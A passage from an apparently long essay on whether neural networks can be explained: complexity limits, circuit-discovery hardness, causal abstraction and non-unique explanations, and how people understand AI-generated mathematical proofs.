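| Knows half the numbers and guesses the rest | 16,600 | 16,600 bits |
| Guesses every digit | 33,200 | 0 |

If a model is asked for the numbers listed in a directory and only guesses, its outputs can be explained in one line, since every digit is equally likely. The more of the numbers it reproduces correctly, the more of the directory the explanation has to contain.

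### How long the explanation has to be

The example also shows why the theorem is weaker than it sounds. A program can always produce an output by containing it, so an output's complexity is never much more than its length. For a single prompt, then, the theorem can't require an explanation much longer than the output. "Queens, New York" has 16 characters, or 112 bits at seven bits per character, and anyone who can read an answer can read an explanation of the same length. A completely faithful explanation might have to be much longer, because it must also give the probabilities of all the other outputs, but the theorem doesn't show this.

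For ordinary prose the requirement is even weaker. Many essays would be good answers to the same prompt, so even an ideal model gives each of them a tiny probability. Its log-perplexity is therefore large, and accounts for most of the complexity on the other side of the inequality. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the theorem would imply nothing about explanations if the complexity were no greater than an ideal model's log-perplexity. Their example of a large difference between the two is a distribution that puts all the probability on one incompressible string. The theorem therefore matters most when the right output is arbitrary and fixed, as with phone numbers.

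They promise to apply the inequality to practical systems but do so only in brief remarks. They don't estimate the complexity of any real task, and they say there is little hope of calculating it. They call it a "hypothesis" that no short program could match a large language model, and support it by pointing out how poor automatic text generation was before such models existed. Their figures are about weights. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits per weight, while a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. This rules out reading the weights, but a faithful explanation could be far shorter than the weights and still satisfy the inequality.

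The theorem sets a stronger limit when one explanation has to cover many prompts. If we treat a long list of prompts as a single prompt, the inequality implies that a global explanation must be about as long as all the arbitrary facts the model has memorised. For a model that knew 100 million random phone numbers, the explanation would be 3.3 billion bits long and would take about ten months to read without sleep, so nobody could take in all of it.

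But nearly all of those bits would be phone numbers. People understand how a printed directory works without reading it, and "the model finds the entry for the name and copies out the number" may be all that someone wants to know about how this model works. Under the theorem, that sentence is unfaithful because nobody could calculate the outputs from it.

### Arguments from intelligence and from rules

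In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) reaches a similar conclusion without this mathematics. He argues that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". Yampolskiy also suggests that every algorithm requires a minimum level of intelligence to understand. If he is right, a system much more intelligent than people might use algorithms that no person could understand.

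Yampolskiy's view is the opposite of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Optimism, but neither side has defined its terms well enough for anyone to test the disagreement. His claim is also more modest than it looks, because it covers only some decisions and applies only to perfectly accurate explanations. Most scientific explanations, including the ideal gas law, would fail that standard.

Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that language models can't be fully explained. On Cheng's account, a full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules describing everything the model does. Such rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program developers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes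 that no such rules exist and that the valuable capabilities are the ones rules can't capture.

The argument fails at the comparison with expert systems. Their history shows that the rules people managed to write down were inadequate, but it doesn't show that all possible rules would be. Cheng almost concedes this when he discusses Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text whose skill nobody could put into words. He says a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, though he thinks nobody could write it in practice. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that some capabilities go beyond readable rules. The capabilities a language model shares with an expert system would still be explainable, and some of those are valuable too.

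Cheng explains the supposed limit by saying that language and logic are discrete while a network's computation is continuous, so translating the computation into them always loses something. But mathematicians routinely describe continuous things exactly with finite strings of symbols, such as $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ for a circle. The account of modular addition likewise describes rotations with a few cosines.

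He also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself, so a model couldn't explain itself. But the theorem is about what such systems can prove. Programmers regularly write programs that print their own complete source code, so a full self-description is possible, although it may not help anyone understand the program.

### Complex systems

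In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, published in Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball compares neural networks to markets and living things. Nobody designed how these work in detail. They came about through a long search for whatever worked, and nothing in that search favoured solutions that people could understand. Ball draws on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if running it step by step is the quickest way to find out what it will do. Wolfram thinks that machine learning is powerful partly because it can use such processes, and that forcing it to be understandable would take this power away.

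Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, irreducibility concerns time rather than length. A program of a few lines can have consequences that nobody can foresee without running it. If language models are like this, they fail de Regt's test of intelligibility. But a process can be irreducible in detail and still have regularities that people can understand. Ball expects engineers to make networks fairly or even very predictable, though perhaps never perfectly so.

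He adds a more practical worry from Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Networks may have a great many features that are active so rarely that researchers can't find them. Olah compares these features to dark matter. They could be the vast majority of features, although he thinks each would matter less because it is uncommon. An explanation of a typical output might then be nearly complete, while an explanation of an unusual one might leave out its main cause.

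In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of mechanistic interpretability research have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the research wrongly assumes that networks can be understood from their smallest parts upwards. They compare networks to complex systems such as the weather or a society, whose behaviour nobody works out that way. They would rather start with patterns across the whole system.

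This argument is about where to look for an explanation, and it gives little reason to think that explanation is impossible. A gas also has countless interacting parts, yet the gas law explains its pressure well without tracking individual molecules. It is also hard to accept that the research has provided no insight, because in the work on the Dallas prompt, swapping one set of activations changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better case if they mean that such successes won't add up to an explanation of the whole model.

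### Searching for a circuit

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Suppose researchers want the smallest set of components that is enough to produce a given output. With 300 components, there are $2^{300}$ possible sets, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Researchers can't try them all, so they need a method that avoids most of the search.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of neurons. They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable. If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of these versions in a reasonable time. Many versions stay intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit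 are small, or when an approximate answer would do. Some less ambitious questions about circuits do have efficient algorithms.

These results concern the hardest cases, and training may produce networks that are much easier to search. Researchers also don't always need the smallest circuit. Nanda and colleagues, for example, explained how a network does modular addition without proving that no smaller set of neurons would work. Still, the results mean that researchers usually can't be sure they have found the simplest explanation, and that a method that works well on small networks may fail on large ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites Adolfi and colleagues, presents a way to find circuits automatically, with provable guarantees.

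### Explaining without reproducing

Rao requires that a perfect explanation reproduce the model's outputs, as do Suzuki and Wang. Causal accounts of explanation, such as Woodward's, don't require this. On these accounts, an explanation identifies what would have changed the output, which is often possible without being able to calculate the output itself. A mechanic can explain that a car stopped because the fuel pump failed without being able to predict how far the car would otherwise have gone.

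Reproducing the outputs isn't enough for a causal explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's two calculators compute the same function by different methods. Rao's definition allows exactly the same explanations for both, so it doesn't capture how each one works. Suzuki and Wang can reply that their theorem also covers internal workings, because the activations can be counted as part of the output that the explanation must reproduce. But the explanation would then have to reproduce the whole record of the computation, which nobody needs to understand how the calculators differ.

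The reply doesn't cover a request for answers to every possible what-if question about a model, including what it would have said to any other prompt. Such an explanation would have to reproduce all the model's outputs. The theorems limit complete global explanations of this kind, but not explanations that select what matters for a particular question.

They also allow for complete explanations of single outputs. If a model has memorised millions of unrelated facts, no short text covers all of them, but each answer may depend on only one. Rao makes a related point about models whose outputs change smoothly. If a credit score changes by at most two points for every $1,000 of income, and nothing else varies, one number describes the score to within two points for everyone who earns within $1,000 of a given applicant. That description stays short however complicated the model is elsewhere. Rao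 claims that explanations also stay short over wider ranges of inputs, but the proof works only where a single value is accurate enough. A wider range may need many different values, and the proof assumes that a short program can supply them.

### Whether good models have to be complex

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds models that people can read, questions whether performance and simplicity usually conflict. In an interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), she describes an early project to predict failures in New York's power grid. The data included barely comprehensible repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. An opaque model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the grid's engineers could see how they worked and point out mistakes in the models and the data. The simple models became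 much more accurate than the opaque ones had been.

Her general explanation is noise. Two borrowers may look identical in every recorded respect, yet one repays the loan and the other loses a job and defaults. No model can tell them apart, so extra complexity has nothing to work with. Noise also makes good models hard to rank. If a model is right about 80 percent of the time, chance typically shifts its measured accuracy on 1,000 test cases by about 1.3 percentage points, so a slightly better model may not look better. Many different models then fit the data about equally well. Statisticians call them the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. If $L(f)$ is a model's error and $f^*$ is the best model available, the set contains every model with

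$$L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon$$

for some small margin $\epsilon$. When the set is large, it often includes a simple model. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under quite general conditions, noise in the data lets simple models perform as well as complex ones.

Suzuki and Wang's theorem is consistent with this. Whether a borrower repays is a single bit, so it has almost no complexity to explain. Over many borrowers, the outcomes that depend on luck raise every model's log-perplexity, so the inequality permits a short explanation.

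Rudin proposes replacing the opaque model, but this doesn't explain the outputs of one already in use. An equally accurate simple model doesn't explain them either, because the two models may reach their answers in different ways. Someone who can choose which model to use can avoid the problem, though, and in the areas she names that choice often exists.

Those areas are loan decisions, predictions of reoffending and many problems in healthcare, where the data are noisy and the outcome depends partly on things nobody recorded. Her argument doesn't apply to tasks that have little noise but require knowing a vast number of facts. The question of which city is the capital of Texas has a fixed answer, and a model that stores more such facts answers more questions correctly. So far nobody has built a simple model that writes programs or answers general questions nearly as well as a large network.

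## Whether experiments on a model single out one explanation

Many explanations may fit the same model, just as many models can fit the same data. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes the tests. Researchers often imply that their explanation is the only one by reporting that they have found "the circuit" for a task. Checking this claim requires a precise test of whether an explanation fits a network.

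### Matching a network to an algorithm

The most developed test is causal abstraction, which asks whether a simple causal model and a network respond alike to matched interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. A researcher writes the algorithm as a causal model $H$, whose variables are the algorithm's intermediate steps. The researcher also proposes a map $\tau$ that translates states of the network $L$ into values of those variables, and a map $\omega$ that pairs each intervention $i$ on the network with one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

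$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention that the maps cover. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm correctly answers what-if questions about the network as well as predicting its ordinary outputs.

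Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which are activation patching under another name. They copy the activations that supposedly hold a variable $X$ from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, and do the same with $X$ in the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,s} \mathbf{1}\big[L(b;\, V_X \leftarrow V_X(s)) = H(b;\, X \leftarrow X(s))\big]$$

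Here $b$ is the base input, $s$ the source input, $N$ the number of possible inputs and $V_X$ the set of activations matched to $X$. The bracket is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

### One network, two algorithms

Exclusive-or is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. An algorithm can compute it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

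A small network can match both. Its first layer has three neurons: $p$ is 1 if at least one input is on, $q$ is 1 if both are on, and $c$ copies B. Its second layer has two neurons,

$$u = p - c, \qquad v = c - q,$$

and the output is on if $u + v$ is at least ½.

| A | B | p | c | q | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | on |
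| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | off |

In the table, $p$ and $q$ match "A or B" and "A and B", while $u$ and $v$ match "A and not B" and "B and not A". Interventions confirm both pairs of matches. The copy of B cancels out in $u + v$, leaving $p - q$. So if an experimenter sets $p$ and $q$ by hand, the output is on only when $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, as "p and not q" requires. If the experimenter sets $u$ and $v$ instead, the output is on when either is 1, as "u or v" requires. All four variables have an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 percent.

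The test can also reject a match. Suppose a researcher guesses that $c$ holds "A and B", which is right for three of the four inputs. Changing $c$ never changes the model's output, but changing "A and B" in the algorithm often changes the algorithm's output. The two outputs still agree on 11 of the 16 pairs of inputs, or 69 percent, so a middling score is weak evidence of a match.

A researcher who began with either algorithm would get a perfect score and might stop there. The two accounts don't really conflict in this network, because they describe successive layers and a fuller account would include both. But a perfect score doesn't indicate that there is more to find.

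### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough to try every circuit, and they searched for explanations in two ways.

Using a strategy they call "where-then-what", Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits that reproduce the network's answers on their own, then worked out what each neuron in them does. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had on average about 536 valid readings, or ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In "what-then-where", they started with an algorithm and searched for activations that match it. They tried two algorithms for exclusive-or and found 159 perfect matches, including some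 for each.

Increasing the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

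Some of these explanations barely differ. In another of their exclusive-or networks, one circuit had 24 readings. Two of them differ only on whether the output neuron computes "not X" or "Y and not X", where X and Y are the two neurons that feed it. These gates give different outputs only when X and Y are both off, and no input turns both off. An experimenter could force them off and observe the output, but the circuit search checked its readings only against ordinary activations. The 159 matches are more troubling, since they had already passed intervention tests. Even so, Méloux and colleagues count any two different algorithms for the same behaviour as incompatible, which would include the two compatible accounts of the network in the table above.

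A toy network might also have more redundant pathways than a real one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied pre-trained language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. It built on a demonstration in Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, where removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked three smaller models who killed the father of the film's main character. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a simpler question, who the main character is, also changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba".

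Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Four neurons were enough to flip the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. The full group could flip the answers to 28 questions of this type, and for 17 of them, at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each do the same. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer was only slightly ahead, but in 4 of the 13 where its lead was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirming. It is plausible, though, because many different small changes can flip a close decision. Part of the non-uniqueness may therefore come from testing what would flip an answer rather than what normally produces it.

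### When the map does the work

The steps of an algorithm rarely correspond to particular neurons in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two matching pairs count as alike, and so do two mismatched pairs. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the results. No sets of neurons corresponded to those steps, but the researchers found a correspondence after rotating the space of activations, which means replacing the neurons' activations with weighted sums of them.

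Rotation is a linear operation, and most researchers allow only linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
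- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the result holds because activations that differ for every input identify the input, so a flexible enough map can recover the input from them and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. When an experimenter changes a variable, the map can translate the change into whatever activations lead to the required answer. The map is then doing the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

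Real networks meet these conditions only approximately, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They had language models from the Pythia family complete sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The right answer is the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size, even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because it assumes that the network succeeds at the task. In the model the researchers followed through training, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training had finished.

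The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the sentences used to fit them. The maps had captured something about particular names rather than a general variable for word order. This suggests testing a map on different inputs from those used to fit it. Another remedy is to allow only linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. Where there isn't, Sutter and colleagues expect that researchers will have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they know of no principled way to do so.

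The choice of map also affects claims about where a computation happens. On a version of the sameness task, linear maps worked poorly in the third layer, which would suggest that the algorithm's variables were no longer there. More flexible maps matched the variables almost perfectly in every layer. Geiger and colleagues accept that what counts as carrying out an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed, and think that prediction and generalisation should guide the choice. This seems right, because applying a map to new names tests a prediction that could turn out to be false.

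### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to track the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings about neural networks. Several popular methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. In one of the paper's own experiments, the researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. They repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and calculated

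$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1},$$

where $B$ is the number of random copies and $n$ is how many of them did at least as well as the trained model. A small value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the trained model's result. The probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer, but in no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to recognise telling words without any help from training.

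The same check can also support a finding. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places did clearly better on the last layers of a Pythia model than on copies that kept the trained word representations but had random weights everywhere else. The model had therefore added information about geography to what was already in the word representations.

Beating a random network is a low bar, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which causal questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. The best explanation $e$ then has the lowest expected error

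$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen set, $q(N)$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. Researchers would also report how uncertain the estimate is. If several explanations tie, they would report all of them instead of whichever one the method happened to return.

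The paper illustrates a tie with the two-neuron "or" network, in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ both copy the input and either can turn the output on. A common test for a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the outputs stay the same. The circuits containing only $h_1$, only $h_2$, and both neurons all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves $h_1$ and $h_2$ tied, and no preference for simplicity can break the tie because the two neurons are interchangeable.

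Testing more interventions does distinguish between the explanations. If the experimenter turns $h_1$ on while the input is off, the output comes on. This rules out the circuit with $h_2$ alone, which predicts no change. Turning $h_2$ on rules out $h_1$ alone in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons is left. In general, testing more interventions can remove explanations from the set that predicts every result correctly, but can never add any. Similarly, in the exclusive-or network, neither algorithm covers the neurons matched to the other, so only an account that includes both layers predicts the effects of intervening on all of them. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

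### Present, used and understood

Researchers can also claim more than an experiment supports even when it has only one reasonable interpretation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. Information is present if it can be read from the activations, and it is used if changing it changes what the network does. Researchers know its role only when they can say what operation the relevant component performs.

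In the exclusive-or network, $c$ holds the value of B perfectly, yet changing it makes no difference to the output. A component can also affect the output without playing the role it seems to, which is harder to notice. Yavuz had a small Qwen model choose between two cities in questions about capitals, and found 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The answers depended on these neurons being on, but there was no sign that the neurons carried any information about which city was right.

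Self-repair makes it even harder to establish what a component does. After researchers remove an attention head, the part of a layer that carries information between positions, later components sometimes make up for some of the loss, by different amounts on different inputs. A small effect may therefore mean that the head does little, or that it does a lot and has a backup. *Position* (2026) also lists, as one of the unstated assumptions of patching, that the patch doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive. If it does, the patched component can look responsible for an effect it doesn't normally have.

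Neuroscientists have met the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches. Briefly silencing it disrupts singing immediately, but if experimenters destroy it permanently, the birds eventually recover their song. In mice, silencing one side of an area that prepares movements disturbs its activity only briefly, but when experimenters silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover in time. It took both experiments to show that each side can restore the other. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting where changing it should and shouldn't have effects.

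### How much non-uniqueness matters

One reply is that several explanations of the same thing can all be true if they describe it at different levels. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but tried to exclude such cases by comparing only explanations of the same kind for the same behaviour. The reply therefore covers some of their 45,543 explanations, such as any that describe successive steps, but probably not all. They also mention a more worrying precedent from physics, where Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions but describe the world in different terms. If some explanations of networks are related in that way, no experiment could distinguish them.

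Another reply is that some structure is stable. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. They change parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether the variants resemble the other model internally as much as they resemble the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, small models built to solve a puzzle by different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average against each other, but 0.01 against models that solved it by counting.

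They also tested Pythia and GPT-2 models of various sizes on naming who receives the gift. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the circuits earlier researchers found in these models, but the evidence isn't fully independent, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which parts were safe to change. Hu and colleagues cite similar results, in which the algorithm stays much the same across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. If this is common, claims about a model's general method are safer than claims about particular neurons.

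When several explanations fit the same experiments, claims that a mechanism is the only one are the hardest to defend. For example, someone who disables the circuit behind a dangerous answer may leave another circuit that can produce it. Predictions about new situations are also less reliable, because two explanations that give the same predictions for every tested input can give different ones for the next.

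Experimental results hold even when several explanations fit them. Swapping Texas for California changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", however many circuits could account for the change. Every acceptable explanation has to include that fact, and anything the surviving explanations all share is as well supported as it would be if only one had survived. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the evidence as identifying a class of explanations rather than a single true one. Researchers can often narrow the class, as Zhong and colleagues did when they found a pattern that fitted the Pizza algorithm but not the Clock.

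## Understanding a proof and understanding a model's output

People can check a mathematical proof written by a language model without knowing anything about the model. Sometimes they can also learn from the proof why the theorem holds, and still not know why the model wrote that proof instead of another. These distinctions began to matter in practice in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems proved famous conjectures faster than mathematicians could read the proofs.

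### Knowing that a theorem is true

Mathematicians had a version of this problem fifty years earlier. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some map needs five colours and considering the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to confirm that if the map contained any of these arrangements, it could be shrunk to a smaller map that still needs five colours. That contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

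The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting this result changes what mathematicians mean by a proof. A person had always been able to survey a proof by going through it step by step, and nobody can survey the computer's part of this one. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. We have much better reasons to trust the computer, but they are empirical and concern how reliably machines and programs work. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof and isn't part of what makes it a proof. On his view, Appel and Haken changed only the method of checking.

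Tymoczko and Teller were arguing about how we know that four colours are enough. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand it as well as know it was true. He thought mathematicians should measure progress by human understanding, partly because of his own experience. As a young man he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years most other mathematicians had left the field, partly, he thought, because his papers established the results without giving readers his way of thinking about them.

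### Two proofs of one sum

Philosophers have tried to say what makes some proofs explanatory. A favourite example is the sum of the first $n$ whole numbers:

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

We can prove this by induction. The formula is right for $n = 1$, since both sides are 1. If it is right for some $n$, then adding the next number gives

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + (n+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2},$$

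which is the formula for $n+1$. It is therefore right for 2, for 3, and so on. Nothing is missing from this argument, but we had to know the formula before we started, and most readers finish without seeing where it comes from.

Another proof writes the sum forwards and backwards. For $n = 5$:

$$\begin{array}{ccccc} 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 & 5 \\ 5 & 4 & 3 & 2 & 1 \end{array}$$

Every column adds up to 6, because each step to the right adds one in the top row and takes one away in the bottom row. The five columns total 30, which is twice the sum, so the sum is 15. With $n$ columns of $n+1$ each, half the total is $n(n+1)/2$.

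Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises the objects in the theorem, so that we can see how the result would change for objects with a different property. Here the property is even spacing. When 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 is written above its reverse, each of the four columns adds up to 18, so the sum is half of 4 × 18, which is 36. The squares 1 + 4 + 9 aren't evenly spaced, and the method fails because their columns add up to 10, 8 and 10. This resembles Woodward's what-if questions, except that we can't intervene on numbers.

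Philip Kitcher instead judged a proof's explanatory value by its place in mathematics as a whole. On his account, a proof explains if it follows one of the few patterns of argument that together yield the most results. The pairing trick does well by this standard because it works for every evenly spaced sequence. But induction covers far more, so Kitcher has to add that a good pattern must also be specific, and it is hard to say how specific.

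Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally don't explain what they prove. If the proof above explained the formula, then the formula would hold for 5 partly because it holds for 1. But we could just as well start by checking 5 and then argue upwards and downwards from there. The formula would then hold for 1 partly because it holds for 5, and the two facts can't explain each other. Some critics reply that the usual upward proof is simpler, so the two proofs need not be equally explanatory.

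Lange's own account starts from whatever is striking about a theorem. Type any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's digits 1 to 9 and then type it backwards, as in 123321 or 159951. There are 16 such numbers, and 37 divides all of them. Sixteen divisions prove this and leave it looking like a coincidence. But the three digits are evenly spaced, so we can write them as $a$, $a+d$ and $a+2d$, and the number is then

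$$1221\,(91a + 10d), \qquad \text{where } 1221 = 33 \times 37.$$

This explains what the 16 numbers have in common, and it also covers numbers that aren't lines on the keypad, such as 135531. Appel and Haken's proof is more like the 16 divisions. It shows that no arrangement on the list can occur in a smallest counterexample to the four color theorem, but it gives no reason common to all of them.

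### An AI proof that experts have understood

OpenAI released more than 370 new mathematical results in October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that people had apparently understood almost none of them by then. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for much of her career, told him the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics. She complained that it cited earlier work without discussing its relevance.

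Mathematicians have made more progress on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Take a function of many bits, each 0 or 1, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is roughly how much flipping it changes the value on average. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that if the function is a polynomial of low degree and its value varies a good deal, some bit must have a substantial influence. The conjecture doesn't apply to the average of a million bits, which has low degree and no influential bit, because that average is nearly always close to ½ and so hardly varies.

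Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why this matters for quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm looks up $T$ bits, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, and so on until the polynomial hardly varies. It can then answer correctly for most inputs, after a number of lookups that isn't vastly larger than $T$. So quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random bits.

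In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with its own research software and an internal Claude model. The proof shows that, for functions that vary by a fixed amount, some bit has influence of about $1/d^6$, where $d$ is the degree. Aaronson wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof, but he believed it because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks formally written proofs, and because other experts had gone through and understood it.

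Four of those experts published an account of it, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They organise the argument into four main steps, each of which leads to the next, starting from a lemma whose proof uses the determinants of two matrices. At each step they discuss how it relates to known results in probability and the theory of Boolean functions. They also accept weaker numbers than the original proof achieves, so that the main ideas are easier to see. Steiner and Kitcher would both recognise this work. Blanc and colleagues looked for what the result depends on and connected it to arguments that mathematicians already use. (They had help from Anthropic's public models.)

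### A proof that nobody has digested

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives one version of the hypothesis, which is about prime numbers. We pretend that each whole number $x$ is prime with probability $1/\ln x$ and use this to estimate how many primes there are up to $n$. The hypothesis is that the real number never differs from this estimate by much more than $\sqrt{n}$. For a million, the estimate is about 78,600 and the true count is 78,498, a difference well under $\sqrt{n} = 1{,}000$.

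On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. Landymore (2026) recounts in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first put the length of a written version at over 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages.

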